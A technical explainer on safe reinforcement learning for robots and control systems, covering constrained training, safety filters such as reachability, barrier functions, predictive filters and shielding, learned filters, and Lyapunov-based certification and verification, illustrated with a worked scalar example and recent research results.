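The CMDP algorithms need no dynamics model and can train neural networks for simulated robots with a dozen joints. But they learn where the limit is by exceeding it. Ray and colleagues trained the point robot for 10 million steps. At the permitted rate of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000, a learner that met the limit throughout training would still take 250,000 unsafe steps. They trained Doggo for ten times as long. They point out that standard model-free learners that don't store past data have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Even choosing among ready-made controllers can be slow. In one set of tests on the building, discomfort took about 2,500 simulated days, or nearly seven years, to settle close to the budget.

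The designer also has to write the cost function, and can leave something out of it as easily as out of a reward. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints merely move the specification problem. They reply that separating the task from the prohibitions helps, partly because a rule against striking people applies no matter what a robot is building.

These algorithms are poorly suited to a budget of zero, which would rule out violations altogether. No policy can stay strictly below that budget, so Slater's condition fails and the theorem of Paternain and colleagues no longer applies. The multiplier update becomes λ + ηJ_c, which can never lower λ, so every violation during training permanently raises the penalty.

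## Can a separate filter block unsafe actions?

Constrained training changes the policy itself. A safety filter leaves the policy alone and checks its outputs. At each step the policy proposes an input û. The filter passes û to the machine if the result is safe, and otherwise replaces it, ideally with the closest safe input:

minimise |u − û|² subject to f(x, u) ∈ S and u within its limits

where S is a safe set. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the policy chose û. If the machine starts in S and the model f is exact, the machine stays in S even when an untrained policy proposes random inputs.

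The scalar machine x′ = 1.2x + u has an input limit of |u| ≤ 0.5 and a state limit of |x| ≤ 4, and its largest safe set is |x| ≤ 2.5. At x = 2, a learner proposes u = +0.3. The next state would be 2.7, which is within the limit of 4 but outside the safe set. Even with full braking (u = −0.5) from then on, the machine would exceed the limit 12 steps later. Staying in the set requires 2.4 + u ≤ 2.5, so the filter lowers the input to +0.1. The machine then moves to 2.5, the edge of the set, where only full braking can keep it safe.

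Finding S is the hard part for a machine with more than one variable. Engineers mainly use four constructions, which differ in how much of S they calculate before the machine starts.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability calculates the largest safe set directly. Let m(x) be the margin to the limit, which is 4 − |x| for the scalar machine. Start with V(x) = m(x) and update every state repeatedly:

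V(x) ← min{ V(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

After k rounds, V(x) is the smallest margin the machine will have during the next k steps if the controller makes the best choices and the disturbance w is as harmful as possible. If V(x) is negative, no controller can guarantee safety for that long. For the scalar machine without disturbances, the region where V ≥ 0 shrinks from |x| ≤ 4 to 3.75, 3.54 and 3.37, and its bound approaches 2.5. The state x = 3 leaves the region in the seventh round, which agrees with the earlier finding that full braking from 3 fails at the seventh step.

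In continuous time the update becomes a partial differential equation,

∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) = 0

where f now gives the state's rate of change. A solver starts from V = m and works backwards in time on a grid of states.

Many HJ filters then pass û while the value stays positive and otherwise switch to the input that leads to the highest value. For the scalar machine at x = 2, such a filter replaces +0.3 with full braking at −0.5, a much larger change than safety requires. Schoellig and colleagues point out that a filter can make smaller corrections by using V as a barrier function.

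The size of the grid is the main obstacle. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the method, calls direct use intractable in most cases because the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Faster hardware has made small problems much easier. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a solver for graphics processors that handles a three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds, with 51 grid points per variable. A four-variable problem takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable and 220 milliseconds with 51. A robot with three or four variables can therefore recalculate its safe set while it moves, instead of looking it up in a table that took minutes or hours to compute, as earlier systems did.

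Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that the exponential growth remains. A standard drone model has 12 state variables. With 31 grid points for each variable and the same time per grid cell, one solution would take more than 400 years, even if the grid fitted in memory.

### Control barrier functions

With a control barrier function (CBF), the designer supplies a function b(x) that is non-negative on a candidate safe set. The filter then looks for the input closest to û that satisfies

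b(f(x, u)) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. If b starts non-negative, this condition keeps it non-negative.

For the scalar machine, let b(x) = 2.5 − |x|, the margin to the edge of the safe set. With α(b) = b, the machine only has to stay in the set, so the filter gives +0.1 at x = 2, as before. With α(b) = 0.5b, the margin can shrink by at most half per step. The margin at x = 2 is 0.5, so the next margin must be at least 0.25. The next state can therefore be at most 2.25, and the filter changes +0.3 to −0.15. If the learner keeps proposing +0.3, the machine approaches the edge more and more slowly, through 2.25, 2.375 and 2.44. α therefore determines how early the filter starts to slow the machine's approach to the edge.

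Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, give the continuous-time version. Suppose that the state changes at the rate F(x) + G(x)u, as it does for many robots. The condition becomes

∇b · (F(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −α(b(x))

which is linear in u. Minimising a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly and reliably. If the barrier condition is the only constraint, there is even a formula for the answer. Write the condition as a · u ≥ c, with a = G(x)ᵀ∇b and c = −α(b) − ∇b · F(x). Then

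u = û + max(0, c − a · û) a / |a|²

If û already satisfies the condition, the second term is zero. Otherwise, the formula replaces û with the nearest input that satisfies it. Motor limits add constraints and require a solver, but the problem stays small. In discrete time, nonlinear dynamics can make the problem non-convex and therefore harder to solve.

Most of the difficulty is in finding b. The obvious choice for the scalar machine, b(x) = 4 − |x|, doesn't work. With α(b) = b, the filter would pass u = +0.3 at x = 3 because the next state, 3.9, is within the limit. But from 3.9, even full braking leads to 4.18, so no available input keeps the state within the limit. A valid b has to account for the motors' limits at every point in its set. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, call constructing such a function the main difficulty for nonlinear machines with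 limited inputs. The functions engineers do find generally cover only part of the largest safe set.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter needs only a small safe set, S_f, and uses planning to extend it. At each step it looks for a sequence of T inputs that

- starts as close as possible to û,
- keeps the predicted states and inputs within their limits, and
- ends in S_f.

Like MPC, the filter applies the first input of its plan and then plans again. If the model is exact, a new plan always exists, because the rest of the old plan still leads to S_f and the machine can stay there for one more step. It can stay because S_f is control invariant.

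For the scalar machine, the policy u = −0.5x never needs more than the available force when |x| ≤ 1, and it shrinks the state by 30% per step. The set |x| ≤ 1 can therefore serve as S_f. With full braking, a plan of T steps can reach it from any state with

|x| ≤ 2.5 − 1.5 / 1.2ᵀ

which is 1.90 for five steps, 2.26 for ten and 2.46 for twenty. At x = 2, a five-step filter has no solution, a ten-step filter changes +0.3 to −0.19, and a twenty-step filter changes it to +0.05. As the plan gets longer, the answer approaches the +0.1 that the exact safe set allows.

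This approach does most of its computation at every step of the machine's operation instead of before the machine starts. For linear dynamics with linear limits, the controller computes each plan by solving a quadratic program. For nonlinear dynamics, it must solve a non-convex problem with T stages in the time available.

Model predictive shielding replaces this optimisation with a simulation of û for one step, followed by a fixed backup policy such as braking to a stop. If the simulated machine reaches S_f without breaking a limit, the filter passes û. Otherwise, it applies the backup policy. The backup policy determines how much of the safe set the filter can use. For the scalar machine, a backup policy that never pushes harder than 0.3 can recover only from |x| < 1.5, although the motor could keep the machine safe when starting from |x| = 2.5.

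### Shielding

Shielding comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it for learners with a finite set of actions. The designer writes safety rules in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. Besides limiting the present state, a rule can require, for example, that a valve stay open for at least three seconds after it opens.

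Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and an open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The learner's task is to save energy, without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The designer builds the shield as follows:

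1. Translate the rules into an automaton, a finite diagram that tracks whether the system has obeyed them so far.
2. Write a second automaton, the abstraction, that includes everything the tank might do.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the controller chooses the valve setting and the environment chooses the water flows.
4. Remove every state from which the environment can force a violation. The remaining states are the winning region.

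The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level is low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could remove 3 litres. The winning region is the finite counterpart of the largest safe set, and removing losing states corresponds to repeatedly updating V in HJ reachability.

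A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses, or correct the chosen action afterwards. If the shield corrects actions, the designer has to decide what reward the learner receives when its action is replaced. If the learner receives the reward for the replacement, training does not discourage unsafe choices. If it receives a punishment, it may learn to avoid them, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training.

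They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, in a limited sense. It blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction. The real machine may behave better than that environment, so a coarse abstraction makes the shield block actions that are safe on the real machine.

### What each construction costs and keeps

The table compares the four filters.

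| Filter | Calculated in advance | Calculated at each step | Effect of more state variables | Share of the largest safe set kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HJ reachability | Value of every grid cell | A lookup, or one small optimisation | Grid grows exponentially | All of it, up to grid error |
| Barrier function | The function b | One small optimisation | Finding b becomes harder | Usually only part |
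| Predictive filter | A small terminal set | A plan of T steps | Each plan becomes larger | More with a longer plan |
| Shielding | Winning region of a finite game | A lookup | Game grows with the abstraction | All that the abstraction allows |

The computation a shield requires depends on the abstraction and the rules, so state variables that don't affect safety add none. The tank's shield, for example, leaves out the heater. HJ reachability is a good choice for systems with up to about four state variables. For larger systems, Weekly and Bayen recommend splitting the problem into smaller ones or learning an approximate value function.

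### Filters that are themselves learned

A learned filter avoids the grid and may avoid the need for equations of motion, but learning introduces errors into the component that is supposed to catch them. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make those errors checkable by giving the learned filter the form of a predictive filter. For a linear machine, a predictive filter solves a quadratic program of the form

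minimise ½ yᵀPy + qᵀy subject to Hy + Wx + d ≥ 0

where y is the planned sequence of inputs. P and q follow from the aim of staying close to û, while H, W and d normally come from the dynamics model and the limits. Yin and colleagues treated H, W and d as unknown and trained them with PPO. The reward penalised violations and changes to the proposed input, and the filter itself was the policy. To save computation, it ran only about ten iterations of a solver instead of continuing until the answer settled.

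After training, a certificate can show that the filter keeps the machine in a chosen set. The check searches over every state in the set and every possible û for the largest distance by which the next state could leave the set. If the scalar machine's filter had learned the constraint u ≤ 2.6 − 1.2x, the next state could reach 2.6, which is 0.1 outside the set, and the filter would fail. With u ≤ 2.5 − 1.2x, the largest excess is zero and the filter passes. For larger machines the exact search is hard, so the method solves an easier, relaxed problem that gives an upper bound on the excess. A bound of zero or less proves that the filter is safe, but a positive bound is inconclusive because the true excess may still be zero or less.

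The certificate reintroduces many of the assumptions that training avoided. It requires a linear system with known dynamics and a solver that runs until it converges. It also applies only after training, so it doesn't prevent violations while the filter learns. Yin and colleagues prove the theorem but don't report computing a certificate for any of their trained filters, so the evidence for these filters is experimental.

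They tested the filter on three simulated systems. The table covers one of them, a cart that balances a pole, and shows the percentage of time steps with a violation. The proposed inputs came from a linear-quadratic regulator with added noise, and more noise pushed the cart harder towards its limits.

| Method | Balancing, noise 5 | Balancing, noise 8 | Tracking, noise 5 | Tracking, noise 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
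| No filter | 78.67% | 85.31% | 23.31% | 97.33% |
| Predictive filter with a model | 0% | No solution | 68.08% | No solution |
| Learned filter, ordinary network | 7.37% | 9.56% | 0% | 0.67% |
| Learned quadratic program | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The learned quadratic program had no violations in 100 runs of each test, and it needed 36 to 120 times fewer arithmetic operations per step than the model-based filter across the three systems. The comparison with an ordinary network is convincing evidence that the structure helps, but the comparison with the model-based filter is less convincing. On the cart, the model-based filter used a linear approximation of nonlinear dynamics. It also failed at high noise on a second system with exactly linear dynamics, where a predictive filter with a suitable terminal set should always have a solution. This suggests that its terminal set was poorly chosen or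 that it had a numerical problem. At low noise, the model-based filter changed the proposed inputs much less than the learned one did.

For systems too large to certify, another option is to monitor the learned filter's errors. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, start from a learned HJ filter and compare its safety predictions with what happens. The filter uses its recent errors to set a range of plausible safety values for the next proposed input, and switches to its safe policy if this range includes unsafe values. In two simulated environments, this method led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially in conditions unlike those in training. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee, since the filter can adapt only after making mistakes.

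*FAITH* (2026) presents a learned filter for high-dimensional systems. Policies trained with this filter had safety rates of 99.98% and 100% in two environments, but the safety rate fell when the researchers cut the maximum penalty on violations to a quarter of its original value.

### Building safety into the value function

A switching filter and a policy trained without it can work against each other. If the policy keeps pushing towards the boundary, the filter keeps intervening and the machine jitters. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replace the pair with one policy that learns reward and safety together. Their method learns two functions. The first, Y, measures the safety of the current policy:

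Y(x, u) = (1 − γ) m(x) + γ min[ m(x), E Y(x′, u′) ]

Here m is the margin to the limit again, and u′ is the policy's next input. With γ close to 1, Y is negative if the policy will eventually break the limit. The second function, Q, combines reward and safety:

Q(x, u) = (1 − γ) min[ r, m(x) ] + γ min[ r + E max Q(x′, u′), Y(x, u) ]

The full version also takes the worst case over disturbances. The last term caps the expected future reward at the safety value, so an input that leads to a violation has a negative Y however large its expected reward.

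The cap must not interfere when the machine is safe, so the method multiplies the margin by a large constant K. The proof that the policy earns the highest reward available to any safe policy requires

K ≥ (2 − γ) R / [ (1 − γ) δ ]

where R is the largest reward per step and δ is the lowest safety value, before scaling, that any safe policy has within the safe set. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.1, K must be at least 1,010. If δ is zero, no finite K is large enough for this proof. The designer doesn't know δ in advance, and Rao and colleagues advise setting K as high as is practical, although large values can make training numerically unstable.

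The convergence proof also requires finite tables of states and inputs, a learner that updates Y much faster than Q, and estimates that come close to a Q that already ranks safe inputs above unsafe ones. The strict guarantee no longer holds with neural networks.

Rao and colleagues tested a neural-network version on 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary disturbed the robot. Each result covers 1,500 test runs. The joint policy's average safety cost per run never exceeded 0.03. A separate safety filter reached 0.35 on its worst task, though both methods averaged zero on seven tasks. The joint policy earned more reward on ten of the 11 tasks, including 3,267 against 1,170 on the one-legged Hopper. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier was poorly suited to a budget of zero, with average costs from 0.25 to 153.

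These results favour joint training when a simulator is available and rare violations are tolerable. A separate filter still has a practical advantage, because engineers can verify it once and keep it while they retrain or replace the policy. A jointly trained policy needs new safety tests after every round of training.

### Too much caution

A filter can keep a machine safe by preventing it from doing its job. Kim and colleagues showed this with a simulated robot in a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. The only place to avoid it was a pocket in the side wall, and the backup policy drove the robot there.

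They compared three filters that rely on this backup policy. Model predictive shielding checks whether the robot could still retreat after following its own policy for one more 0.1-second step. A backup CBF keeps the robot in states from which it could retreat immediately. The third filter, gatekeeper, searches for the longest time, up to 10 seconds, that the robot could follow its own policy before switching to the backup.

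Model predictive shielding left the policy's input unchanged in 55.3% of steps, and the backup CBF did so in 28.8%. With either filter, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. Gatekeeper left the input unchanged in 87.5% of steps, and the robot reached the goal. Kim and colleagues also proved that gatekeeper accepts the policy's input in every state where model predictive shielding does. When they ran the search in parallel, it took 1.3 milliseconds per step, about the same as model predictive shielding.

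Much of the caution therefore came from how the filters checked safety, and a better check removed it while adding little computing time. But gatekeeper has to predict the obstacle's motion further ahead, and a poor backup policy still limits all three filters. The averages come from only five trials per scenario.

Even a filter that keeps the whole safe set can stop a machine from making progress. If a policy always proposes +0.3, the filtered scalar machine settles at or near x = 2.5, where it is safe but useless. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows the same problem in simulations with obstacles, where many filtered trajectories got stuck at unwanted resting points, some on the obstacles' edges. After the researchers trained the controller and filter together, trajectories from the same starting points reached the target. This supports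 Rao and colleagues' case for coordinating the two, but without giving up the separate filter.

### No safe input to choose

The filter's optimisation may have no solution. Control invariance rules this out in theory, but in practice a disturbance can push the machine out of the set. Suppose a gust adds 0.1 to the scalar machine's state at every step while the learner keeps proposing +0.3. Under the filter that only requires staying in the set, the machine goes from x = 2 to 2.6. Returning to 2.5 in one step would then take an input of −0.62, more than the motor can deliver. The barrier filter's extra margin delays the problem by only one step, as the state reaches 2.35 and then 2.525.

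A filter with a soft constraint always returns an input, which is full braking for the scalar machine at 2.6. An HJ filter can also always return one, by choosing the input with the highest value. This keeps the controller running but doesn't restore the safety guarantee. At 2.6, full braking moves the machine to 2.62 even without another gust.

The more reliable remedy is to include the disturbance when calculating the safe set. For disturbances of up to 0.1, the largest safe set is |x| ≤ 2, as an earlier section showed. At x = 2, the filter then replaces the action +0.3 with −0.5, so accounting for the gust makes the filter more restrictive.

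### When the model is wrong

Every guarantee above applies to the filter's model. If the scalar machine's true factor is 1.3 instead of 1.2, its largest safe set is |x| ≤ 1.67. At x = 1.6, which is inside this set, the filter predicts that u = +0.3 will lead to 2.22 and allows it, but the machine moves to 2.38. The filter still treats 2.38 as safe, although no input can now prevent a violation.

A filter with a bad model can be less safe than no filter. In Yin and colleagues' tracking test at noise level 5, the cart violated its limits in 68% of steps with the model-based filter and in 23% without a filter. The linear approximation is one likely cause.

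The model doesn't have to be accurate in every detail. A shield's abstraction can be coarse as long as it includes everything the real machine might do. Other filters can treat model errors as part of the disturbance if the designer can bound them, which is the subject of the next section. Fast HJ solvers could also recalculate the safe set whenever the estimated friction or wind changes. Weekly and Bayen propose this but have not yet tested it in a safety filter with changing disturbances.

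A filter learned without a model can still depend on a simulator's accuracy. Yin and colleagues trained theirs in simulation, so its record of zero violations applies only to the simulated cart. Using a real cart would avoid the simulator's errors but cause real violations during training.

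## What must be known about a system before a learner can be proved safe?

The filters in the previous section all depend on a model or a simulator. A learner cannot replace this knowledge with trial and error alone, because its first trial may be fatal.

Suppose a learner controls the scalar machine but doesn't know which way round the motor is wired. The next state is either 1.2x + u or 1.2x − u, and the machine can be kept safe as long as |x| ≤ 2.5. At x = 2.3 the state would move to 2.76 without any input, so the learner has to brake by at least 0.26. An input of −0.26 does this for one version of the machine but pushes the other to 3.02, which is beyond recovery. Every input makes at least one of the two versions unrecoverable, so no algorithm can guarantee a safe first step.

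At x = 2 the learner can safely find out which wiring it has by applying an input of 0.1, which leads to either 2.5 or 2.3, both safe. This works only because the learner already knows the factor of 1.2, the two possible wirings and that its starting state is far enough from the edge.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, point out that safe learning is impossible in general without assumptions about the system. A trial provides information about one state and one input, so the learner needs a reason to expect similar behaviour at nearby states and inputs. If the dynamics are discontinuous, even a slight change in the policy can have drastic effects.

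Prior knowledge can take several forms:

- **Exact dynamics.** The learner knows f and only has to find a good policy.
- **An approximate model with an error bound.** The true dynamics lie somewhere within a known range.
- **Smoothness.** A Lipschitz constant L limits how quickly a function can change, so two points a distance d apart have values that differ by at most Ld.
- **A safe starting policy.** It keeps the machine safe in at least a small region.
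- **A simulator or recorded data.** The learner can build its first model or policy before it controls the machine.

Exact dynamics allow the strongest guarantees. Mahmud, Abudia and colleagues (2021), in *Safety aware model-based reinforcement learning for optimal control*, use them to move the limits out of reach. For a limit of |x| < 4, their method replaces x with

s = log[ (4 + x) / (4 − x) ]

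which is 1.10 at x = 2, 6.68 at x = 3.99 and infinite at the limit itself. Any policy that keeps s finite therefore keeps x within its limits. However, the method doesn't limit the input. It would not help the scalar machine at x = 3, where the motor is too weak to brake.

### What a better model is worth

As the previous section showed, a filter built for the wrong factor can allow states from which the machine cannot recover. If the exact factor is unknown, a learner can still avoid this mistake when given a range that contains the factor. The largest safe set for a factor a is |x| ≤ 0.5 / (a − 1). This set shrinks as a grows, so the highest factor in the range determines how far the learner can safely go.

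| Known range of the factor | Certified safe set |
|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.3 | \|x\| ≤ 1.67 |
| 1.15 to 1.25 | \|x\| ≤ 2.00 |
| 1.19 to 1.21 | \|x\| ≤ 2.38 |
| Exactly 1.2 | \|x\| ≤ 2.50 |

Data can narrow the range. Suppose the learner knows the present state exactly and measures the next one with an error of at most 0.08. Subtracting u and dividing by x gives the factor to within 0.08/x. At x = 0.4 the error is up to ±0.2, which is too imprecise to help. At x = 1.6 it is up to ±0.05, so a reading of 1.2 narrows the range to between 1.15 and 1.25 and extends the safe set to 2. The most informative trials are therefore near the edge of the certified set, and the learner has to work outwards in stages.

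The result can be trusted only if the measurement error is no larger than assumed. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.16, the same reading is compatible with a factor of 1.3, and the "certified" set of 2 includes states from which the machine cannot recover.

### Error bounds from data

For a nonlinear machine, the unknown is a whole function instead of one number. Engineers often start with an approximate model and learn a correction to it. A Gaussian process treats this correction as a random function. The designer chooses a kernel k(z, z′), which specifies how closely the function's values at two points are related, where each point z combines a state and an input. The data then determine a prediction μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) at every point. For a single measurement y at the point z₁, with noise variance s² and k(z, z) = 1, the formulas are

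μ(z) = k(z, z₁) y / (1 + s²)

σ(z)² = 1 − k(z, z₁)² / (1 + s²)

A common kernel is exp(−d² / 2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two points and ℓ is the distance over which the function changes noticeably. With ℓ = 1 and s² = 0.01, σ is 0.10 at the measured point, 0.80 at a distance of 1 and 1.00 at a distance of 3. Far from the data, the measurement barely reduces the uncertainty.

A safety proof needs a bound that holds for all states and inputs at once:

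|f − μ| ≤ βσ, with probability at least 1 − δ

Berkenkamp and colleagues use a value from the theory of Gaussian processes,

β = B + 4s √(G + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where G measures how much the data can reveal about the function, and B limits the function's size and roughness. The designer has to assume a value for B. With s = 0.1, G = 10 and δ = 0.01, raising B from 1 to 5 raises β from 2.6 to 6.6, and a finite set of measurements cannot confirm that the chosen B is large enough.

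The kernel is an assumption too. If the designer sets ℓ to 10 in the example above, σ at a distance of 3 falls from 1.00 to 0.31, with the same single measurement. If the function really changes over a distance of 1, this bound is too narrow.

Schoellig and colleagues illustrate the problem using a simulated car on bumpy ground, where one stretch of the track has no measurements. A Gaussian process with well-tuned settings gave suitably wide bounds across the gap. A simpler regression model did even better when it used periodic functions that matched the bumps exactly. With the wrong settings or functions, both models' predictions were biased and their bounds were too narrow.

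A controller then used a Gaussian process model to drive the car under a speed limit. The car broke the limit when the controller ignored the model's uncertainty. A safety margin of two standard deviations reduced the violations but made the car perform worse. Adding measurements from the gap recovered some of the lost performance without violations, so a better model can improve performance as well as safety.

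The computation for a Gaussian process typically grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. Many researchers therefore use an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained separately on the same task, and take the spread of their predictions as σ. Ensembles can handle large data sets and many state variables, but no theorem guarantees that the true error is below βσ. All the networks may agree on a wrong answer, especially where there are no data. Schoellig and colleagues consider reliable uncertainty estimates for neural networks an unsolved problem.

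### Lyapunov's theorem

An error bound covers one step, while a safety proof has to cover every later step as well. Lyapunov's method connects the two with a function V that behaves like energy in a machine with friction. It must satisfy three conditions:

- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other state
- V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every non-zero state with V(x) ≤ c

If the dynamics and the policy are continuous, every run that starts in the region V(x) ≤ c, called a region of attraction, stays there and converges to zero. The theorem lets us check a single step from each state instead of analyzing infinitely long runs.

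For the scalar machine, take V(x) = |x| and the optimal policy u = −0.79x, capped at 0.5. Above x = 0.63 the motor is at its limit, but V still decreases while x < 2.5, so any c below 2.5 satisfies the theorem. If the factor is known only to be between 1.1 and 1.3, V has to decrease for every factor in that range, so c must be below 1.67.

Finding V is usually harder than this, but reinforcement learning can suggest a candidate. Without a discount, the total cost of following a policy satisfies

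V(x) = cost + V(x′)

so V falls at every step that has a positive cost. With a discount, the equation becomes V(x) = cost + γV(x′), and V can rise, as it does in the first section's example with γ = 0.1. A learned value function is therefore only a candidate, and its decrease still needs checking.

### Using data to enlarge a certified region

Lyapunov's theorem can also guide exploration. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, used it to learn how large the region of attraction is for a fixed controller. The 2017 method also improves the policy. It starts with a policy that is stable near the target and a Gaussian process for the model's errors, and repeats these steps:

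1. Improve the policy using the current model.
2. For each state on a grid, calculate an upper bound on V at the next state, V(μ) + L_V βσ, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V.
3. Find the largest c for which this bound is below V(x), by a set margin, at every grid state with V(x) ≤ c.
4. Consider the states and inputs that keep the machine in this region even under the worst plausible model. Take a measurement where the model is most uncertain, and update the Gaussian process.

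The margin in step 3 accounts for the states between grid points. It equals

[ L_V L_f (L_π + 1) + L_V ] τ

where L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy, and τ is the largest distance from any state to the grid. For the scalar machine with V = |x|, the expression in brackets is about 3.15. With τ = 0.01, V has to fall by at least 0.031 at every grid point, which it does only up to x = 2.34. A grid ten times finer extends the result to 2.48. It needs ten times as many points for one state variable, but a million times as many for six.

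The check also fails very close to zero, where V is too small to fall by the full margin. In that region, the method assumes that the starting policy is already stable.

Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the learner stays inside the true region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ. They also proved that an idealised version eventually certifies at least as large a region as a comparison method that starts with almost exact knowledge of how V changes.

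They tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum with a motor too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model used too low a mass and left out friction, so the starting policy worked only in a small region. The new policy was a neural network with two layers of 32 neurons. After 50 measurements, its certified region was larger than the initial one and lay inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning.

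In the practical version, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2 because they found the theoretical bounds too conservative. A bound of two standard deviations holds about 95% of the time at a single state, but the theorem requires it to hold at all states together. If the errors at 100 states were independent, all 100 bounds would hold only about 1% of the time. Errors at neighbouring states are correlated, so the real figure would be higher, but the theorem's overall guarantee no longer follows. The test is good evidence that the algorithm can explore carefully, but it doesn't confirm the stated probability.

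### Training a neural Lyapunov function

The theory above assumes that somebody supplies V, but no general recipe exists for nonlinear machines. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, illustrate the difficulty with a small system whose state variables change at the rates

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂

The state always settles at zero, yet no polynomial can serve as a Lyapunov function for this system.

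A neural network can represent many more shapes. The training program samples states and adjusts the network to reduce a loss such as

V(0)² + Σ max(0, −V(x)) + Σ max(0, V(x′) − V(x))

in which each term penalises violations of one of Lyapunov's conditions. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds a quadratic term to the network, so that training starts with a simple bowl shape and the network only has to learn how the true shape differs from it.

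A loss of zero proves nothing about states that were not sampled. For the scalar machine, V = |x| decreases at x = 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.4, but not everywhere up to 2.6, because the machine moves from 2.55 to 2.56. Researchers therefore pair the training program with a verifier that searches for states where V does not decrease. The verifier adds each counterexample to the training data, and training and verification repeat until none remain. If this loop fails, the machine may still be stable, since a different function might work.

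### Proving that no counterexample exists

Some verifiers encode the whole question as a logic or integer programming problem. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logic with arithmetic, search for any state that violates a condition. Mixed-integer programs treat each neuron as a switch, because the popular ReLU neuron computes max(0, z), which either outputs zero or passes its input z unchanged. Both approaches scale poorly, since N neurons have up to 2ᴺ on-off patterns.

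Bound propagation is faster but less precise. It takes a range of states and calculates the range of possible outputs. For the scalar machine under full braking, states between x = 1 and x = 2 lead to next states between 0.7 and 1.9. Comparing these two ranges shows only that V = |x| changes by between −1.3 and +0.9, which doesn't prove that V decreases. The true change is 0.2x − 0.5, which lies between −0.3 and −0.1. The estimate is loose because it ignores how the next state depends on the present one.

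Branch-and-bound tightens a loose estimate by splitting the problem into smaller ones. If the verifier divides the range from 1 to 2 into 16 equal pieces, the simple estimate proves a decrease on each piece. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains how modern verifiers reduce splitting by using linear expressions in x instead of fixed ranges. For the scalar machine, a linear expression gives the exact answer without splitting. These verifiers can also split a problem by fixing a neuron as on or off, and they process many pieces at once on graphics processors.

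*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) goes further by using limits on the function's curvature. Each calculation takes slightly longer, but the tighter bounds rule out much more of the search space.

Yarbrough and colleagues instead divide the states into regions where every neuron stays either on or off. Within each region V is linear plus a constant, which simplifies both checks. V is positive throughout a region if it is positive at every corner other than zero. Its slope is constant there, so only the machine's dynamics can make the decrease condition nonlinear. In their two-variable example, a network with eight neurons has 256 possible on-off patterns but only 16 regions. The first candidate for V failed in ten of them, and each failure supplied a counterexample for further training.

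Their program found these regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools, and it proved stability for systems that other leading verifiers could not handle. But they also proved that checking this type of Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A single bad state is enough to reject a candidate, but no known algorithm can quickly prove in every case that none exists.

A related type of proof covers a fixed number of steps. Akinwande and colleagues verify that a machine with a neural-network controller reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states from every starting state in a given set. Their method links the controller and the dynamics across time steps, so it doesn't treat related errors as independent. They report a significant improvement over earlier solvers.

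Systems with many state variables are still hard to prove safe. Akinwande and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the best existing solvers could not yet handle the networks and nonlinear dynamics used in autonomous systems, citing the drone-racing system Swift as an example. The pendulum that Berkenkamp and colleagues certified has only two state variables, while a standard drone model has 12.

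Verification also requires prior knowledge. All these programs need the dynamics f. They can treat model errors as a bounded disturbance, but the designer has to supply the bound.

### Safe exploration with less prior knowledge

Two methods explore much larger systems than a grid can cover. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy, while *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) starts from recorded data and a definition of failure.

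| | Wendl and colleagues | Eisele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Needed at the start | A policy that is safe under every plausible model | Recorded data and a list of failure states |
| Formal guarantee | Expected cost within a budget in every training episode, with high probability | None if the learned model is wrong |
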